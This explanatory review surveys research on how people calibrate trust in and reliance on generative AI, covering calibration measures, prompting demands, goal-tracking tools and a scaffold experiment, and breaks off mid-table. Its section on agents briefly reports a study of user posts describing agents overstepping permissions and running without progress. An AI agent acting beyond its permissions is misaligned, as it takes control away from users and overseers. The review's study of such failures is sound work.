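# How people judge and calibrate their trust in generative AI, and what helps them do it better

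## Metacognition, trust and how calibration is measured

Generative AI systems, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, produce new text, images or computer code on request. Their output is usually fluent and often correct, but a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, so users have to keep deciding how much to believe. Psychologists study such decisions as part of metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. The developmental psychologist John Flavell popularised the idea in the late 1970s while studying how children become aware of their own mental processes. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* that metacognition also explains much of the trouble people have with generative AI, from wording a request to deciding whether to use the result.

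### Monitoring and control

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft an email to her landlord. The draft is polite and well organised, and it states that the landlord must return her deposit within thirty days. As she reads it, she slightly doubts the deadline. That doubt is monitoring, the part of metacognition that assesses. Control is the part that acts on the assessment. She may look up the rule, ask again with the name of her city, cut the sentence, or decide that the doubt is too small to bother with and send the email.

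Monitoring and control both began before the draft existed. For Tankelevitch and colleagues, monitoring includes a clear awareness of one's goal (what should this email convey?) and confidence in one's own ability, while control includes breaking a task into parts and changing strategy when the current one fails. Monitoring and control also affect each other. If the tenant looks up the rule and finds the limit is twenty-one days, she will read the rest of the draft with less confidence and probably check more of it.

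People can fail to notice a possible error, or notice it and fail to act. Even a careful user has nothing to act on if she feels no doubt about a wrong figure. If she does doubt the figure but emails it anyway, her monitoring has worked but hasn't helped her.

### Three judgements that are easy to confuse

The tenant doubts whether the answer is right, and her user confidence is the probability she would give to its being right. She also has some idea, perhaps a vague one, of whether she could have written the email herself and of how good an email she and the chatbot have produced together. The probability she attaches to either of these judgements about her own performance, alone or with help, is a form of self-confidence. Model confidence, which she will probably never see, is the probability the AI system assigns to its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared model confidence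 with users' confidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, and found that model confidence matched the actual rate of correct answers much better.

People seem to distinguish between some of these judgements. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports a study from early 2024 in which 200 American adults planned events such as a camping trip, with the option of advice from GPT-4. Before and after each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves, in the AI's information and in their ability to work with the AI. Those who asked for advice tended to start with more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. But participants' ratings of the AI's information and of their ability to work with it were so closely correlated (0.77 before the task and 0.82 after) that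 the researchers merged them.

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked participants to estimate scores instead of giving ratings. The 246 participants solved twenty logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT-4o. They then estimated how many they had got right with the AI, how many they would have got right without it, and how many the AI would have got right alone. Their estimates averaged 16.5, 11.6 and 17.7. The actual averages were 12.98 for participants with the AI, 9.45 for an earlier sample of people without AI, and 13.65 for the AI alone. The average estimates were in the correct order, but each was two to four points too high. A good measure of confidence therefore has to assess separately whether people rank performance correctly and whether they estimate its level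 correctly.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Trust lies between these judgements and action. The usual starting point for studying it is *Trust in automation* (2004), in which the engineers Lee and See reviewed more than two decades of work with autopilots, navigation systems and factory controls. They treat trust as an attitude, that is, a person's expectation that some agent, human or machine, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, which for generative AI means accepting, changing or discarding an output.

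Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology to connect trust to reliance. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

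People's trust in a chatbot can differ from how much they rely on it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of invented facts, shallow reasoning and bad mathematics, but still used AI heavily, largely because it was available. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that how often participants followed the AI's recommendations had a correlation of 0.425 with their scores on a questionnaire about trust and intended reliance. The scores therefore account for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

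### Appropriate reliance

Whether reliance is appropriate depends on whether the output is correct. Accepting a correct output and rejecting an incorrect one are both appropriate, so the two possible errors are accepting an incorrect output and rejecting a correct one.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

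The tenant has under-relied if they delete the sentence when the landlord really has thirty days, and over-relied if they keep it when he has twenty-one.

Adding up the two appropriate cells and reporting a single percentage can mislead badly. Suppose an AI system is right nine times in ten and a user accepts everything. Her reliance is appropriate in 90% of cases, though she has exercised no judgement and has accepted every error. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder case from an experiment. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The gain must therefore have come from cases in which the AI was right. Testing whether explanations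 help people catch mistakes requires looking at the bottom row of the table by itself.

Another weakness of the table is that it ignores what the user thought beforehand. Someone who works out the right answer before seeing the AI agree is counted in the top left cell, even though she didn't rely on the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 had participants answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. This design lets researchers focus on cases where the user and the AI disagreed. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the user switched to the AI's answer, out of those where she began wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she kept her own answer, out of those where she began right and the AI was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework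 for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives another reason to collect the user's own answer, which is that researchers can then calculate the best result anyone could have reached by combining her information with the AI's, and compare her actual result with it.

These measures fit multiple-choice questions better than emails, because few people write their own draft before asking for one, and hardly anyone accepts or rejects a draft whole. Colombatto and colleagues therefore measured the degree of reliance by how closely the text of a participant's plan resembled the AI's. But high similarity doesn't show that the user copied the right parts.

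### Bias, calibration error and discrimination

Confidence comes in degrees, which allows finer measurement. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being correct. For example, someone who reports 75% confidence over many answers is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are correct (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

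Suppose a user reads ten AI answers and states how likely each is to be right. She gives 90% to six of them and 60% to the other four.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 23 points |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 10 points |
| Mean 78% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 18 points |

The simplest measure is bias:

bias = mean confidence − accuracy = 0.78 − 0.60 = +0.18

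A positive value means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. (Usage varies. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* uses "metacognitive bias" for average confidence alone, without subtracting accuracy.)

Because bias is a difference between two averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. Imagine a user who gives 90% to five answers and 30% to five others, with three right in each group. Her mean confidence is 60%, her accuracy is 60% and her bias is zero, although she is 30 points off every time. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin without regard to its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

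ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. For the user in the table, ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.18. This equals her bias only because she was overconfident in both bins. For the user whose errors cancelled, ECE is 0.30.

Discrimination needs a different measure, usually the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of right answers that fall above each level of confidence against the share of wrong answers that do. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

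AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (number right × number wrong)

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 8 pairs the right answer was rated 90% and the wrong one 60%, in 12 both got the same rating, and in 4 the wrong answer got the higher rating. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (8 + 6) / 24, or about 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The half credit for ties matters when people use only a few ratings. Steyvers and colleagues print the formula without it, which here would give 8 / 24, or 0.33, and make the ratings wrongly appear worse than guessing. Real AUC values are often close to 0.58. Fernandes and colleagues found an average of 0.62 when people rated their own answers to the logic problems, with mean confidence of 82% on right answers and 77% on wrong ones.

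Suppose another user sees the same ten answers and reports 60% confidence in each. Six are right, so her bias and calibration error are both zero. All 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied, so her AUC is 0.5. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her decide which answers to check.

A person can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) imagine someone who answers 60% of general knowledge questions correctly, and who gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her mean confidence is 86%, so her bias is +0.26, and her calibration error is 0.38. But her AUC is 1, so anyone who knew her habits could use a cutoff of 85% to separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Discrimination matters more for choosing which answers to check, while the level of confidence matters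 more for deciding whether a tool is accurate enough to use at all.

Ten answers can illustrate these measures but are far too few to estimate them. Even with forty answers per person, Steyvers and colleagues thought their data too sparse to compute calibration error for individuals, so they computed it for whole groups. AUC also depends on how hard the task is. Fleming and Lau point out that a person who is purely guessing cannot tell her lucky hits from her misses, so a low AUC may reflect a difficult task rather than poor self-knowledge. They prefer measures that compare how well a person tells her right answers from her wrong ones with the best that her performance on the task would allow.

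They also warn against studies that collect only one overall rating. If a user says after an hour's work that the chatbot was "about 80% accurate" and the true figure is 60%, researchers learn that her estimate was too high, but not whether she could tell the good answers from the bad ones. To find that out, they need her to rate each answer separately.

### Why agreement and trust scores are not enough

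Many experiments use simpler measures. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight recorded how often participants agreed with the AI, and eight recorded how often they switched to its answer. These rates show how much the AI influenced people, but not whether people judged its advice well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that either always argued for the correct answer or always argued for the wrong one. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, the consistently helpful assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48% of the time.

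Researchers can check a stated probability of 70% against how often the answers are right, but a rating of 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire corresponds to no particular rate of correct answers, so they can't say how much too high or too low it is. Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do, is sound, but testing it requires measuring trust and performance on the same scale. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reviewed the questionnaires and tests now in use and concluded that trust scores predict willingness to rely on AI but don't measure competence. Asking people to rate their own competence doesn't solve this problem. Verí pooled three studies and found a correlation of only 0.055 between self-rated and tested knowledge of AI, though all three came from one research programme, and a broader set of studies could well give a different figure.

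Calibration also leaves out how users act on their beliefs. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording of an AI explanation ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's own confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the answers they chose were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the subject knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the AI were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions.

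## What working with generative AI asks users to monitor and control

The measures described so far apply once there is an answer to judge, but work with generative AI usually begins earlier, with a loosely defined task and an empty text box. Tankelevitch and colleagues compare the user to a manager who delegates to a team. The manager has to know what she wants, divide it into tasks she can explain, judge the work that comes back, and change the plan if the work isn't good enough. An AI user has to do much the same when she writes prompts, evaluates outputs, and decides whether to use AI at all.

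### A policy brief from prompt to final draft

An analyst at a city council has to write a two-page brief on whether to cap short-term holiday rentals. She asks a chatbot to "write a policy brief on short-term rentals" and gets two pages on the advantages and drawbacks of home-sharing. The pages contain no errors, but the councillor who wants the brief mainly cares whether a cap would bring down rents. The analyst half knew this, and if she had written the brief herself, she would have focused on rents without ever stating that aim. She has to state it in a prompt, so she first has to become aware of it. She also has to break the task into parts (the evidence on rents, the city's legal powers, the options, a recommendation), because each part needs different instructions and material.

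When a draft disappoints, it can be hard for a user to tell why. The prompt may have been vague, the model may be bad at this kind of task, or the output may have been unlucky and worth generating again. To choose between these explanations, the user needs a realistic idea of how well they write prompts. The user also has to be willing to change their approach, which Tankelevitch and colleagues call metacognitive flexibility. They discuss a 2023 study in which Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues asked non-experts to improve a chatbot by prompting it. Participants drew firm conclusions from a few attempts and avoided effective kinds of prompt even after the interviewer had demonstrated them.

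Suppose the next draft is better. It claims that a cap in another city cut rents by 8%, and it includes a confidently worded paragraph on the council's legal powers. The analyst knows housing research and looks up the 8%. She knows little law but leaves the legal paragraph in because it reads well, overrating her ability to judge it. Tankelevitch and colleagues treat self-confidence as central to evaluating AI output because people with too much of it miss errors, and people with too little rewrite paragraphs that were fine. Their evidence comes mostly from older kinds of AI. When Chong and colleagues (2022) studied people who received AI advice on chess, participants' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on the advice, but their confidence in the AI did not. Nobody had yet run comparable experiments with generative AI when Tankelevitch and colleagues wrote.

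The analyst also had to decide what to hand over to the chatbot. She could write the brief alone, use the chatbot only to summarise studies, or let it draft everything and then edit. To choose well, she had to compare how well she would do with and without AI, counting the time spent prompting and checking. Some people misjudge this. Prather and colleagues (2023) saw programming students repeatedly edit suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and then abandon them, though Kazemitabaar and colleagues found no over-reliance among novices in another study that year. Research on memory aids suggests a less visible error. People with less confidence in their memory use more reminders, even after researchers account for how good their memory is. An analyst who underrates her own writing may likewise hand over a brief that she would have written better herself.

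### Why a classifier demands less

Suppose the council also uses a classifier, a program that sorts rental listings into "probably legal" and "probably illegal". An inspector still has to decide whether to believe each result. But someone else chose the task, the listing goes in as it is, and the council can tell her how often past results were right. Tankelevitch and colleagues attribute the extra demands of generative AI to the range of inputs it accepts and tasks it can do, and to the originality and variability of its output.

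| Property | Chatbot for the brief | Classifier for listings | Extra demand on the chatbot's user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible input | Accepts a request at any level of detail | Accepts a listing in a fixed format | Know the goal and state it |
| Wide range of tasks | Could do any part of the brief | Does one job | Decide which parts to hand over |
| Original output | Pages of new text | One label | Judge many claims, and notice what is missing |
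| Varying output | May give a new draft each time | Normally gives the same label each time | Tell a bad prompt from bad luck |

Organisations used to do much of this work. When a company automates a factory, engineers decide which tasks to automate, and they train the operators. With general-purpose AI, users decide which tasks to automate, and many have no training in how to do so.

Longer outputs are also harder to evaluate. The inspector can read a label in a second, but the brief may contain thirty separate claims. Ackerman (2014), whose work Tankelevitch and colleagues draw on, found that the longer people spent on a reasoning problem, the less sure they needed to be before giving an answer, even when they could reply "I don't know". A policy brief also has no answer key, so the analyst may never find out which of her judgements were wrong.

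Forshaw, in *The Metacognition Paradox*, adds that AI removes the cues that normally make people monitor themselves. If the analyst had tried to write the legal paragraph alone, she would have got stuck and realized that she didn't understand the law. She gets no such warning when the AI writes it for her. Forshaw calls the need to monitor one's own thinking and the AI's reasoning at the same time "double metacognition". The argument is plausible, but Forshaw hasn't yet tested the design principles that follow from it.

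### Supporting users or reducing the demand

Tankelevitch and colleagues propose two remedies. One is metacognitive support, which helps users plan, evaluate themselves and manage their work. Before drafting, the chatbot could ask the analyst who will read the brief and suggest a way to divide it up. Afterwards it could ask which paragraphs she feels able to check. (*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports an experiment with support of this general kind in essay writing.)

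The other remedy is to design systems that need less monitoring and control. An interface could show the analyst which sentences the model is least certain about and which part of her prompt led to which part of the draft. It could also give her a few well-chosen settings, since more settings are not always better. In Perry and colleagues' (2022) study of coding assistants, half the users changed none of the model's settings, though many of them produced insecure code.

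The two remedies overlap, since an explanation that saves the analyst some monitoring may also teach her to monitor. Both also take effort to use. Tankelevitch and colleagues distinguish metacognitive demand from cognitive load, the total mental effort a task takes. Typing a prompt instead of speaking it adds load but hardly any metacognitive demand. A question about the reader of the brief may improve the analyst's monitoring, but she still has to stop and answer it. The researchers hypothesized that better metacognition would save more effort than the support requires. They also suggest withdrawing support gradually as users learn, because that worked best in research with students.

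### The rival account: a wrong picture of the system

Other researchers think the main problem is what users believe about the AI. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) starts from a standard distinction in interface design between the gulf of execution, the difficulty of getting a system to do what you want, and the gulf of evaluation, the difficulty of making sense of what it did. A chatbot narrows the first gulf, because the user no longer has to find the right menu. But a text box doesn't help people form their intentions as older software did, with buttons that matched things they were likely to want and metaphors, such as the clipboard, from which they learned what to expect.

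Subramonyam and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the gulf of envisioning and divide it into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing what task to set that is within the model's abilities. The instruction gap is not knowing how to ask, and the intentionality gap is not knowing what output to expect. Their example is the request "Write a toast for Taylor", which leaves out that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and that the toast should be funny and last about five minutes. These gaps largely resemble the demands of prompting described above, but Subramonyam and colleagues attribute them to users' lack of an adequate mental model, an internal picture of the system that lets them predict what it will do.

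Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, go further and treat mental models as the primary mechanism behind reliable work with AI. People expect a chatbot to behave either like ordinary software, which works or doesn't, or like a human colleague, whose weaknesses they can guess, and both expectations mislead them. The paper's "triadic framework" has three layers: how the system generates text, how people work with it, and how they think about its nature. The metacognitive demands belong to the third layer. The framework synthesizes other people's research, and Shin (2026), who reviewed it, asked for the paper to state more clearly that its seven recommended practices are untested hypotheses.

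*Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a mathematical model from 2026, shows how a wrong belief about an AI's success rate can alone lead a worker to use it badly. In the model, she chooses whatever is best for her given how often she thinks the AI succeeds. When the true rate is 65%, she may rely on the AI too much if she believes it is 70%, and she does more by hand than she should if she believes it is 60%.

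If the mental-model account is right, giving people an accurate picture of the system should correct most misuse, and a new version should cause even careful users to make mistakes if their picture is out of date. On the metacognitive account, two analysts with the same accurate picture could still get different results. Both may know that the chatbot gets nine legal paragraphs in ten right, but only one realises that she couldn't recognise the wrong one. The accounts also conflict over whether to start by teaching people about AI, as the mental-model account suggests, or by helping them judge their own abilities.

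The evidence doesn't settle whether users' mistakes come from a wrong picture of the system or from a failure to monitor and correct their own judgments. Forshaw cites a finding from the logic-test experiment by Fernandes and colleagues that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This counts against the idea that general knowledge about AI is enough, but knowing about AI in general is different from knowing how well ChatGPT does on logic problems. The chatbot study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues fits both accounts, because its participants wrongly expected the model to respond as a person would and then failed to revise that expectation when the evidence went against it. To separate the accounts, researchers would have to tell every user how accurate the system is on the task at hand, then see whether misplaced self-confidence still leads to mistakes.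 The papers that set out the two accounts are conceptual, and none of them reports such a test.

Another option is to change the AI. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls for better interfaces and for models that understand users better. If the model had guessed that the analyst wanted a brief about rents, she would have avoided the first failed draft. But it could also have guessed wrong without her noticing.

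### A field experiment with 250 employees

The most direct field evidence comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*. In August 2023 they gave ChatGPT accounts to a randomly chosen half of 250 employees at a Chinese technology consulting firm for about a week. Supervisors, who didn't know about the experiment, then rated everyone's creativity on a five-point scale. Employees with ChatGPT averaged 4.14 and the others 3.05. Two outside raters also scored each employee's short written answer about protecting privacy at work, and gave the ChatGPT group higher marks for novelty (3.11 against 2.78) and usefulness (3.15 against 2.87).

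At the end of the week, employees reported how often they had used metacognitive strategies, such as keeping track of whether their approach was working. They also rated their "cognitive job resources", meaning access to useful information and the chance to switch tasks or take a mental break. ChatGPT raised these ratings by 1.01 points among employees whose strategy use was one standard deviation above average, and by 0.26 points, which could be due to chance, among those one standard deviation below. Employees with more resources were more creative. Sun and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helps creativity by supplying these resources, and that it supplies more of them to people who monitor and steer their own thinking.

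The paper's figures don't support the summary of this result from MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers, which said employees with ChatGPT were more creative "only if they had high levels of metacognitive strategies". For each extra point on the strategies scale, ChatGPT's effect on supervisors' ratings grew by about 0.14 through resources (0.62 × 0.23). The rest of its effect shrank by 0.17, though that change could be due to chance. The two changes roughly cancel out, so ChatGPT raised ratings about as much for employees who reported many strategies as for those who reported few.

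The outside raters' scores do show larger gains from ChatGPT for employees who reported more strategies, but only because such employees did especially badly without it. Among people without ChatGPT, with resources held equal, each extra point on the strategies scale was associated with an answer rated 0.51 points less novel. Among people with ChatGPT, there was almost no relation (−0.06). The theory predicts instead that strategic people will do especially well with ChatGPT.

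Sun and colleagues also didn't preregister the study, and they measured strategies by self-report after people had already used ChatGPT. They argue that self-report bias can't produce the kind of interaction they found. The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT raised creativity ratings in this firm and fair evidence that employees who described themselves as strategic felt they got more out of it, but weak evidence that their work improved more than other employees' work.

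### Is this just skill under another name?

A sceptic could say that "metacognition" adds nothing to this explanation, because someone who is good at writing briefs already knows what a brief needs, divides the work sensibly and spots mistakes. Tankelevitch and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a task into parts isn't purely metacognitive. The explanation could also be circular. If the only sign that a user lacks metacognitive flexibility is that she keeps using a bad prompt, the lack of flexibility can't explain why she keeps using it.

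One way to test the objection is to measure ability separately and see whether self-judgement still predicts anything. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Caplin and colleagues in which participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. Participants with lower ability gained more from AI help, but among people of equal ability, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more. If good calibration were just another name for ability, better-calibrated participants should have gained less. The paper's own data come from 227 radiologists who diagnosed X-rays with AI assistance. More accurate radiologists tended to gain less, and this tendency became stronger and statistically significant once the analysis controlled for calibration. This would be expected if skilled radiologists are also better calibrated,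 and skill reduces the gains from AI while calibration increases them. These are correlations, though, and neither experiment used generative AI.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports an attempt to calibrate people's self-confidence directly. When participants who had received calibration help disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever was more confident. Their final accuracy beat the AI's 75%, while participants without the help did no better than the AI. But the group with help was already 78% accurate before seeing any advice, so the help may have improved their skill at the task as well as their calibration.

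The objection therefore fails for confidence, because people of any ability can be too confident or not confident enough. It is stronger for awareness of goals and breaking tasks into parts, for which Tankelevitch and colleagues left the comparable tests to future research. The self-reports in the field experiment do little to settle this, because the main analysis adjusts for employees' past job performance but not for the possibility that better performers gain more from ChatGPT.

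### When an agent works through many steps alone

An AI agent plans and carries out many steps by itself, such as searching, running code and editing files. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code. The share of interactions in which users delegated a task to it rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

If the analyst gives an agent her whole brief, she has fewer chances to correct its work, so more depends on her first instruction. She may not think to specify which years of rent data to compare. The agent will then choose the years, which could determine whether the cap appears to work. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites studies of AI-made charts in which models made similar consequential choices without users noticing.

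The analyst now also has to evaluate what the agent did, as well as what it wrote. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), to approve an agent's steps properly, a user has to assess each decision as an expert would, foresee side effects, follow the plan, and remember what the agent has already done. Current interfaces give users little help with this.

Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected. They sorted the failures into 23 types, from overstepping permission to continuing to run without making progress, and then asked 73 experienced users about each type. The failures that participants considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who hadn't. This could be because experience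 teaches users what to look for, or because people who never noticed a failure couldn't report having experienced it. These ratings are also opinions, which may differ from what people would actually notice.

One safeguard is for an AI agent to ask the user's permission at every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably for routine commands that a careful user would approve too, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic thinks reviewing can become a habit, and it has made a mode with less manual review the default on several plans. It reports that this mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that more experienced users had already begun to approve fewer individual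 steps and interrupt more often.

When users make fewer decisions while an agent works, they have to exercise more of their judgement before it starts and after it finishes. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising coding agents, describes how software developers cope by concentrating their effort on planning, giving some of the supervision to other agents, and turning checks they keep repeating into something reusable. The analyst could likewise settle a detailed plan before the agent begins, or have a second agent check the citations. With a second agent, she would have to judge how well it checks them, and she may be no better at that than she was at judging the legal paragraph.

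## Setting goals and planning prompts

A plan also gives the analyst a standard for judging a draft. If she has decided only that she wants "a policy brief on short-term rentals", a balanced overview of home-sharing fits that description. She can check its facts and fix its grammar, but she is unlikely to notice that it leaves out how a cap would affect rents, because she hasn't decided that it must cover this. She will probably judge it on its tone and length instead.

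People who write without AI settle many of their goals while they plan. Subramonyam and colleagues describe planning as the phase in which writers decide whether to inform, persuade or entertain, and organize their ideas. A chatbot will write a full draft even if the user has done neither.

Users who do state goals may still judge the output only by the goals they mentioned. In *OnGoal*, Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025) watched ten people use an ordinary chat window to write an article that had to meet six goals. Participants often put everything they could think of into a long first prompt. They then checked later replies only against that prompt and overlooked any goal it had left out, even though the full list stayed on the screen.

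### Tools that make goals and steps visible

Several research groups have built interfaces that help users put their goals into words. *Prompt Middleware* (2023) gave users buttons and menus, and turned their choices into a detailed prompt. But designers can't foresee every task people will bring to a chatbot, so *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (Drosos, Williams and colleagues, 2025) had a language model generate options to suit each request.

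Suppose a user asks an AI system to explain a spreadsheet formula. One model offers a few settings for the explanation, such as its level of detail and learning objective, each with a default already selected. A second model writes an explanation that follows those settings. If the user changes the learning objective from applying the formula to troubleshooting it, the explanation changes immediately. They may not have known they wanted to troubleshoot until they saw the option.

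Sixteen knowledge workers tried both the generated options and a fixed menu, using GPT-4 Turbo. They rated the generated options more effective for controlling the output (6.4 against 5.8 out of 7), but not significantly more useful for understanding the material, though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Participants also had trouble predicting what an option would do. One saw no difference between explanations for beginners and for intermediate users until they asked for a longer answer. The study didn't include an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show whether either menu beats plain prompting. Microsoft has since turned the method into free software for developers, described in *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls*.

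Coscia and colleagues built OnGoal, a tool that tracks a user's goals over a whole conversation. After each message, GPT-4o extracts the user's goals, merges them with earlier ones, and classifies the chatbot's reply as confirming, contradicting or ignoring each goal. The results appear under the reply as green, red or yellow marks. Clicking on a mark opens an explanation and highlights the sentences used as evidence.

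Ten more people used OnGoal for the same writing task. They had to please two imaginary bosses, one who wanted informal language, storytelling and rich imagery, and another who wanted formal language, research and plain facts. They reported less mental demand than the people who used the ordinary chat window, and they tried more ways of getting their goals across. They also rated the replies higher for meeting the goals (4.5 versus 4.1 out of 5).

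The replies may not have been better. An article can hardly be both formal and informal, so marks that high seem generous. The system also evaluated replies in the ordinary chat window, without showing the results, and counted about as many satisfied goals there as with OnGoal (3.8 and 3.7 of roughly six). Only OnGoal's users could see the verdicts. They agreed with them more often than the other group did, and were more confident when they agreed. Coscia and colleagues attribute this to having the verdict on the screen. Yet the same users rated the verdicts only 2.9 out of 5 for accuracy, the lowest mark they gave to any stage of the system. One participant changed a "no" to a "yes" after reading the explanation, while another complained of "fighting the LLM for what I wanted". Nobody tested whether the verdicts were correct. A tool like this reminds the analyst of her own standard, but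 it may also lead her to believe that a draft meets the standard when it doesn't.

Other tools let users edit the goals directly. *IntentFlow*, a writing tool by Kim, Son and colleagues (2025), extracts the user's goals and more specific intentions from her request and displays them as separate parts she can change. On the tool's project page, Chin and Kim (2026) report that 12 users shifted from repeatedly correcting drafts to checking and refining them, with less effort and frustration. Goals also change as people write, and an academic writer who tried a similar tool in *From Intention to Text* (2026) liked being able to revise the plan at any stage: "I don't need to be scared of losing the direction."

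Breaking the task into steps gives the user smaller things to judge. AI Chains, which Wu, Terry and Cai introduced in 2022, splits a request into several smaller ones, prompts the model with each, and joins the results. The user can edit any step. In 2024 Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared two ways of dividing up a data analysis. The "phasewise" version separated the work into a few large blocks (assumptions, plan, code), and the "stepwise" version went through a series of smaller subgoals. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, which reviews such tools, reports that both versions helped users steer the AI and verify its work. If the analyst's chatbot listed its assumptions first, she could see which years of rent data it would compare, and correct them before they affected the conclusion.

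### An experiment with 297 workers

The studies of generated options, of OnGoal and of IntentFlow each had 12 to 20 participants and relied mostly on what they said about the tools. More recently, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research reported a much larger experiment that also measured the quality of the work. They tested a scaffold, a temporary structure in an interface that leads the user through a step of thinking.

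The researchers recruited 297 Americans online, and each wrote two persuasive briefs. One was about whether a city should give its employees a four-day week, and the other about how a consulting firm's client should launch hybrid working. Everyone used GPT-5.3 in a chat panel next to an editable document. A randomly chosen 153 participants also had the scaffold for the first brief, but nobody had it for the second.

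A participant with the scaffold began by typing a request in her own words. She then saw a panel about her goal, with fields for the message she wanted to convey, the intended reader, the effect she wanted on that reader, her main objective, and how much depth the brief needed. A second panel then suggested ways to analyse the question, a structure for the brief, and issues to address. The AI generated these suggestions from her request and earlier answers, and she could accept them, edit them or ask for others. The AI wrote a draft only after this planning. Participants in the control group could do the same planning in ordinary prompts, but their interface did not direct them to do so.

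GPT-5.4 scored every brief from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, such as the quality of the argument and the feasibility of the proposal. In a trial run, its scores depended partly on headings and layout, and briefs from the scaffold group had more headings. The researchers therefore removed all formatting before the final scoring.

Briefs written with the scaffold scored 0.09 points higher on average, a gap of 0.29 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = 0.29). On the second brief, the group that had used the scaffold earlier was still 0.06 points ahead (*g* = 0.21). Both differences were statistically significant but small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen brief from the scaffold group would outscore one from the control group about 58% of the time on the first task and 56% on the second, where 50% would mean no effect.

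| | First brief: scaffold | First brief: control | Second brief: scaffold earlier | Second brief: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
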